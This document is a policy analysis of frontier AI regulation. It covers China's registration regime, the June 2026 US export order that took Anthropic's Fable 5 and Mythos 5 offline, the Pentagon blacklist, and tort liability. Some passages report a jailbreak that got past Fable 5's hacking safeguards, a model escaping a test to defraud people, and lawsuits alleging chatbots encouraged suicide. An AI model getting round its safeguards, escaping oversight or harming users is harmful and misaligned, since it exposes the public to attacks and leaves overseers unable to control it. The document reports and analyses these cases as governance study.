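China comes closer to licensing. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this includes general-purpose chatbots, and companies treat registration as permission to launch. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. A company submits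 its documents and test results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and forwards them to the national office. The CAC publishes lists of registered services and had registered 346 by the end of March 2025.

A technical standard from 2024 sets out what companies must test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: political content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from a separate set that it should not answer. China has since made this a national standard.

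The 2023 measures contain a short enforcement pyramid. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn a company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For some violations, China's Cybersecurity Law also lets them close a website or revoke a business licence. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

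Chinese officials have used these powers mainly against small operators. In Chongqing, for example, local regulators acted against websites that sold access to ChatGPT without a security assessment. In June 2025, the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. There is no well-documented case of the CAC suspending a leading Chinese developer's main model over a catastrophic risk. Large developers may comply because they know what the CAC could do to them, which would make the CAC a benign big gun. The CAC may also catch most of the problems it cares about at registration, before a service launches.

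Catastrophic risk is not a separate ground for refusing registration or suspending a service. The measures prohibit content that endangers national security, and officials could probably apply this to a model that helped people make weapons. But the required tests focus on what a chatbot tells its users, so a model could pass them and still be capable of a serious cyberattack. A Chinese standards committee addressed loss of control and weapons in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, but companies don't have to follow it.

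The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and suspending a company's chatbot would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

### What remains of the claim that no regulator has an apex sanction

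The law gives regulators in both the European Union and China a severe last-resort sanction, contrary to the claim that they lack one. The European Commission can tell any developer to take a model off a market of about 450 million people, and Chinese officials can suspend a public AI service. Both can do so after milder measures have failed, as the enforcement pyramid requires.

Even so, neither regulator has a clear power to stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, and neither can halt an American company's work in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped the reactors at Peach Bottom when it closed the plant, but an American model withdrawn by the European Commission would keep running in the developer's data centres. Withdrawal would therefore work mainly as a deterrent, because the developer would lose European revenue.

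## Export law as a substitute and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used export law to make Anthropic switch off its two best models everywhere, including inside the United States. Neither the European Commission nor China's regulators can make an American developer do this. Congress wrote export law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals.

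### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking or dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model widely.

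On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, it required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). The requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own employees and to foreign citizens living in the United States, except permanent residents.

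TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that a customer's lawsuit later alleged Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

### Two accounts of the weakness

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

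David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Lutnick's letter instead cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain or use the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

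Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few simple, already known software flaws. The statement did not mention a request to withdraw the model. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

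Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak did little to help an attacker. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, and the government never published technical evidence of its own. Officials could still have been reasonably worried on 12 June, because a credible company had warned them about a model with exceptional hacking ability and they had little time to check the warning.

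Whether officials tried persuasion first matters more for responsive regulation. According to Sacks, they asked Anthropic to act and escalated when it refused. If they made no such request, they started at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic and the government then negotiated daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted the foreign employees of both Anthropic and those partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in the talks. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline.

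Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research.

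Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. If the technique was as minor as Anthropic said, the filter made the product less useful for only a small gain in security.

The end of the dispute followed the theory more closely than the beginning. Lutnick relaxed the order in stages as Anthropic cooperated, and he kept the power to restore it, so the company had a continuing reason to keep its promises. The European Commission can make a developer's promises binding in a similar way, but under a statute that sets out the procedure, whereas Anthropic's promises rest on a letter and the threat of another order.

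### The law behind the letter

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

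The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls an item by adding it to a published list. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on that company at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and they have often preceded broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign person in the world, whereas earlier letters had usually named particular customers.

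Export law can apply inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California, it has legally exported them to China.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither clearly applied. One, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using this provision to restrict people from every country, including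 those with no connection to military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft contracts.

The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section describes an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying such technologies. On 18 June, members of Congress sent a letter asking Commerce whether it had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked for the facts behind the finding about military intelligence.

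### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Users of Fable 5 send text to a data centre and get an answer back. The model's weights stay on the server, so users never receive a copy. Commerce's order therefore depended on treating access to a model as a transfer of the model.

Commerce had long taken the opposite view of ordinary software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreign customer use a program over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied heavily on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

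Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought that the government's authority was at least plausible, but that the strength of its case depended on what officials were controlling. The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. But a control on the weights would affect only people who could access them, mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would not justify cutting off the public.

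Officials could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some hacking software is a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build it might count as technology. Even then, officials would need a reason to block all answers to foreigners and not only dangerous ones. Rozenshtein thought they would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The legality of the order could therefore depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

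Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as one. The essay applies the same reasoning to the argument about the models' answers. Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models themselves without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make, and answers not yet generated are only potential.

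The essay expects Commerce to reply that access can amount to a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations already address a similar problem with object code, the form into which a computer translates human-readable source code. People mostly can't read object code, but a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreign national inside the United States is still not a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session one.

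Other laws would not clearly have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the use of the power behind them against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could have put the models on its published control list, but the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden administration's category for model weights.

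Congress may also have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it became law, the objection that access is not an export would be much weaker, although Commerce would still have to show that the model itself was a controlled item.

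On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that uses Anthropic's models to build software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority and asked the court to cancel it. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have applied to them even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

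The Harvard Law Review essay makes a more convincing legal argument than the government about ordinary users, while the government's case is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But the legal merits did not matter much in June, because a person who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years under the Export Control Reform Act. Few executives would risk that to test a legal theory, so an order of doubtful legality can still stop a company for as long as officials want.

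### How the order compares with an apex sanction

The table compares the June order with the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn.

| | US export order of June 2026 | EU power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, and an interim control on emerging technology | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
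| What it stops | Access by foreign persons anywhere, including the developer's own staff | Supply of the model in the EU |
| Milder formal steps | None | Information requests and evaluations, which the Commission may skip |
| Penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties, including prison | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Use by early December 2026 | Once, for 18 days | Never |

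Commerce's export order had both models offline within hours, while the Commission took almost two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. The threat of prison also avoids Coffee's deterrence trap, since it does not depend on how much the company can pay. Finally, the order showed that the American government would act against a leading developer, which the Commission has yet to do.

The order was even partly incapacitating, because it covered foreign employees and could therefore interrupt research inside the company, which a European withdrawal could not do. But Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. Officials defended the order on security grounds, but for two weeks it made the models' security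 harder to study.

Other developers could learn little from the order about how to avoid a similar one, because Commerce had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would act. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same test to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials could come to use this scale as a standard.

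Unpredictability weakens deterrence because a threat affects a firm's choices only if the firm can reduce its risk by behaving better. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order like this would cost a developer $500 million. If officials imposed it on 30 per cent of developers that ignored their concerns, and never on those that addressed them, a developer would save $150 million on average by cooperating. If they also imposed it on 20 per cent of cooperative developers, cooperating would save only $50 million, a third as much, even though the order would be just as severe.

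Developers who believed Anthropic would have had less reason to cooperate, which is the more worrying outcome. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the release to test Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, it cooperated and then lost its best product over a minor flaw, which is the sucker's payoff in Scholz's game. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a reasonable request, so other developers could expect to avoid a similar order by agreeing to such requests.

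The order also skipped the middle of the pyramid. Officials had no formal AI sanction between asking Anthropic to act and cutting off access worldwide. They could still have written a narrower order. The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners, and Commerce could presumably have included those exemptions from the start.

It is also unclear whether Commerce treated developers equally. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The model underneath Fable 5's safeguards was more capable than its competitors, which could justify stricter treatment. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. Whatever Commerce's motive, other developers could reasonably suspect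 that Anthropic's political position influenced the order. Those that did may have concluded that staying on good terms with the administration mattered more than improving their safeguards.

Finally, Anthropic had no quick and independent appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but that takes time, and the models stay offline in the meantime unless a judge intervenes. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted independent courts to check severe sanctions, but here the government's power was greatest in the first few days, before a court could realistically have acted.

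Most of these faults come from how Commerce used the law, and Commerce could fix some of them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control naming the technical characteristics it is worried about, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence. Just Security doubts that the government can do much better than one-off private letters unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

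### What export law cannot reach

The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Export law does not restrict a US citizen who uses an American model in the United States. The order also covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law this term means a change of user within a foreign country.

A developer that verified its users' identities could comply with a similar order and keep serving American citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic's experience gives every developer a commercial reason to build identity verification. Commerce may therefore have weakened its most powerful sanction by using it, although a developer would still lose its foreign customers and the help of some of its staff.

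Many of the dangers that safety frameworks cover have no clear connection to exports. Export law lets officials decide who may receive a technology, but it does not set standards for how carefully a company must test it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July could happen without anyone giving a foreigner access to a model, and an American could use a model to commit a serious crime against other Americans. Officials might still threaten an export order to get a careless developer to change its testing, but they would have to present a domestic safety problem as a risk of foreign espionage, and a court might not accept that.

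Export law is even harder to apply to published weights. The regulations exempt software that a company has made widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for Fable 5, which people could use but not download. The argument would be much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can copy, so Commerce would have to stop a developer before it published the weights.

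American export law also gives Commerce no practical way to switch off a foreign developer's model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, so anyone who wanted that help could have got it from Kimi while Fable 5 was offline.

### OpenAI's limited release and the claim of de facto licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company had shown officials what the model could do and, at their request, at first gave access only to a few trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, which is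 a larger concession than telling officials who they were.

OpenAI may have given in because it saw what had happened to Anthropic, but the timing alone does not prove this. A sanction against one company often influences others, as the Florida study of industrial plants found.

OpenAI might have done the same without the June order. President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and that order envisaged that developers would show new models to the government before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic had restricted its earlier Mythos model to a few organizations before anyone threatened it with export controls, because it thought a wider release was too dangerous. OpenAI could have had the same worry about GPT-5.6. It might also have agreed to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products and shapes the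 rules it must follow.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", which is some evidence that the company acted under pressure and not simply by preference. His remark does not show whether the pressure came from the export order or from the request itself. A launch plan from before 12 June that OpenAI then changed, or testimony from the people who made the decision, would be better evidence. The order probably made the government's request harder to refuse, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

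Adam Conner's argument that these events amount to de facto licensing is strongest in Anthropic's case. Between 12 and 30 June, the company needed an actual licence, and Lutnick decided which organizations could use Mythos 5. Some of that control continues, because Anthropic's commitments extend to future models and Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke those commitments. Anthropic therefore has good reason to get officials' agreement before each major release, even though no law requires it.

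The evidence for a licensing system is weaker for the rest of the industry. OpenAI accepted a delay, but it released a version of GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and one short delay doesn't show that it regarded government approval as necessary. A better test would be a developer releasing a model after officials had asked it to wait. If the government then did nothing, that would show that compliance with the supposed licensing system was largely voluntary.

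If developers do treat approval as necessary, they bear many of the burdens of licensing with few of its protections. A company that applies for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can challenge a refusal. Under the arrangement that followed the June order, officials can change what they ask for from one release to the next. This helps them keep up with a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets them ask for things that have little to do with safety. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but said the power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

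### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government had already used a different severe measure against Anthropic. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security "supply chain risk" on 3 March, according to Gulf Times, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise or sabotage military systems.

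The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

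On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which concerns government procurement. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in continuing to use Claude (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

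The designation is much weaker than a shutdown. It keeps Claude out of the military's systems and stops defence contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but Anthropic can still train models and sell them to everyone else. Excluding a company from government contracts could serve as one of the missing middle sanctions in an American pyramid, since it costs the company money without halting its work. But a regulator would have to use it against developers that took too little care, whereas the Pentagon used it against one that refused to loosen its own restrictions. Other developers could conclude that strictly limiting how customers use their models is a commercial risk, when a safety regulator would want them to learn nearly the opposite.

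### What Commerce has done since June

Commerce addressed remote access again in November, this time with a published rule. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Among other things, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

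The new rule covers access to chips and leaves open whether access to a model is an export. A chip is a physical product that BIS already controls, so officials can attach conditions to its use without arguing that the customer has received any technology. But the new rule shows that Commerce can write a general rule about remote computing, with a stated purpose and terms that apply to every company.

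As of early December, Commerce does not appear to have written one for models or sent another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Its power to do so still rests on the same untested reading of the law. A developer that received such a letter would probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

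## Lawsuits, court orders and insurance as a substitute

American courts can make a frontier developer pay damages for harm it has caused, which may persuade it to be careful. They can also order it to stop what it is doing, which damages cannot force it to do. Courts can use either remedy without a statute about AI, and private victims can sue as well as officials.

### When liability works better than regulation

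In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) compared two ways to control dangerous activities: making companies pay for the harm they do and setting safety rules in advance. He thought the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which mostly favours liability over safety rules. To write a rule, officials have to know which precautions work, whereas liability lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. But developers don't fully understand their models either, and a company that wrongly believes its safeguards work won't worry about damages it doesn't expect to pay.

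Liability is also cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to check every company. But the saving would be small because there are so few frontier developers.

The other two considerations favour regulation. The threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The largest developers could pay for almost any ordinary accident, but probably not for a pandemic. Victims may also never sue. If a terrorist used a model to help design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was. When a developer skips a safety test and no harm results, nobody has a loss to sue over.

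Shavell concluded that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a related model in which using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little about the risks and companies escape part of their liability.

### A harm too large to pay for

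Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can pay at most $500 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $50 billion, but the developer's own expected payment is at most $5 billion. It would therefore spend no more than $5 billion to remove the risk, although society should be willing to spend up to $50 billion. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer would spend no more than $2.5 billion.

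The developer also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller unless it can get the harm below $500 billion. A precaution that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $40 billion on average but save the developer nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the same point in a Noema essay, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

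Even so, $5 billion is 5,000 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Liability gives this developer a much stronger reason to be careful than the state AI laws do, although $5 billion is a tenth of what the risk would justify.

A developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If precautions costing $4.5 billion would cut the developer's risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a developer under strict liability would still face $1 billion in expected damages after taking them. Its total cost would be $5.5 billion, compared with $5 billion in expected damages if it did nothing, so it would not take them. Under negligence, the precautions would free it from liability, so it would take them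 and pay only the $4.5 billion.

That advantage depends on a court being able to determine what reasonable care required, which nobody yet knows for many frontier risks. Weil prefers strict liability, and in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he names the need to prove negligence as one of two main gaps in current law.

### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

The other gap is that courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to use them to charge developers in advance for catastrophes they could never pay for afterwards. If a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the victim's loss and the larger risk it took.

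In the example above, $45 billion of the expected loss falls on society because the developer cannot pay. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a near miss, and courts would respond with $150 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment rises by $45 billion, which closes the gap. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the award would have to be $900 billion, more than the developer has. With these figures, punitive damages for near misses can close the whole gap only if the chance of a near miss is at least 9 per cent.

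Weil acknowledges this limit in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He concedes that developers might work hard to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. He proposes that courts award the most damages where preventing the smaller harm would also have helped to prevent a catastrophe. That makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how closely the two risks are related, which AI researchers dispute.

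Constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $100 million of damage would support a punitive award of about $900 million, less than a hundredth of the $150 billion in the example. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which leaves some room for Weil's idea, but a statute alone might not be enough to make it work.

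Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought it should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

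### User misuse, causation and delay

Many of the harms that worry governments would involve a user who intends them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Courts also ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and Ball thinks that test does not work for a technology that can assist almost any human activity.

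Ball also doubts that lawsuits would reach the right company. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in the United States, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. Judges and juries without technical expertise would then write the first real safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Only about half of the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

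The telephone comparison is the weakest part of this. A phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls, whereas AI developers already watch for misuse and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Ball also notes that the government regulates many of these protected industries heavily. That supports replacing lawsuits with regulation, and Ball's own plan would protect developers from misuse suits only if they accepted oversight by private bodies. He does not object to liability when a model acts without a user, and thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face in July.

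Causation may be a bigger problem than misuse. A court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a hacker used one of three models and nobody could tell which, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so none would normally have to pay. Even when the evidence identifies the model, its developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic said something similar in June about the flaws that Fable 5 had found.

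Lawsuits are also slow, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. In March 2026, more than 15 years after Instagram's launch, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes.

### Where the cases against developers stand

Most of the suits against AI developers over physical harm concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, delusions or violence. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on methods. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help and had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his misuse of the product (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For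 Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

By February 2026, a San Francisco court had coordinated twelve of these cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count is unusual because it challenges what a developer does before releasing a model, when many of the risks covered by safety frameworks arise.

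If a chatbot is legally a product, victims can sue over a defective design without relying only on negligence. In the leading ruling, from May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

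Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads it as rejecting the argument that AI tools fall outside product liability by definition. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the question as still open. The parties settled, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. In the Meta and YouTube case, the judge declined to extend product liability to social media, and the jury decided the case on negligence.

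In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Even if the court disagrees, the plaintiffs will have to show what was wrong with the design. National Law Review points out that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so it is hard to say which part was defective or what a safer version would have looked like.

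As of early December, none of these cases appears to have produced a final judgment against a frontier developer. A court could still order a developer to pay far more than the fines under state AI laws. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Civil suits can therefore provide some of the painful mid-level sanctions that American AI law lacks, although regulators do not control when private victims sue.

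US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers who publish details of how their models work from some suits over professionals' use of AI. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in January. Since the start of 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing that they are not liable because an AI acted autonomously.

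A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Court orders that stop conduct

An injunction can incapacitate a developer as completely as suspending its licence, because a judge can fine a company that defies the injunction or jail its executives. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* argues that damages alone are unlikely to make chatbots safer, because companies in industries such as tobacco and opioids made lasting changes when courts combined damages with injunctions.

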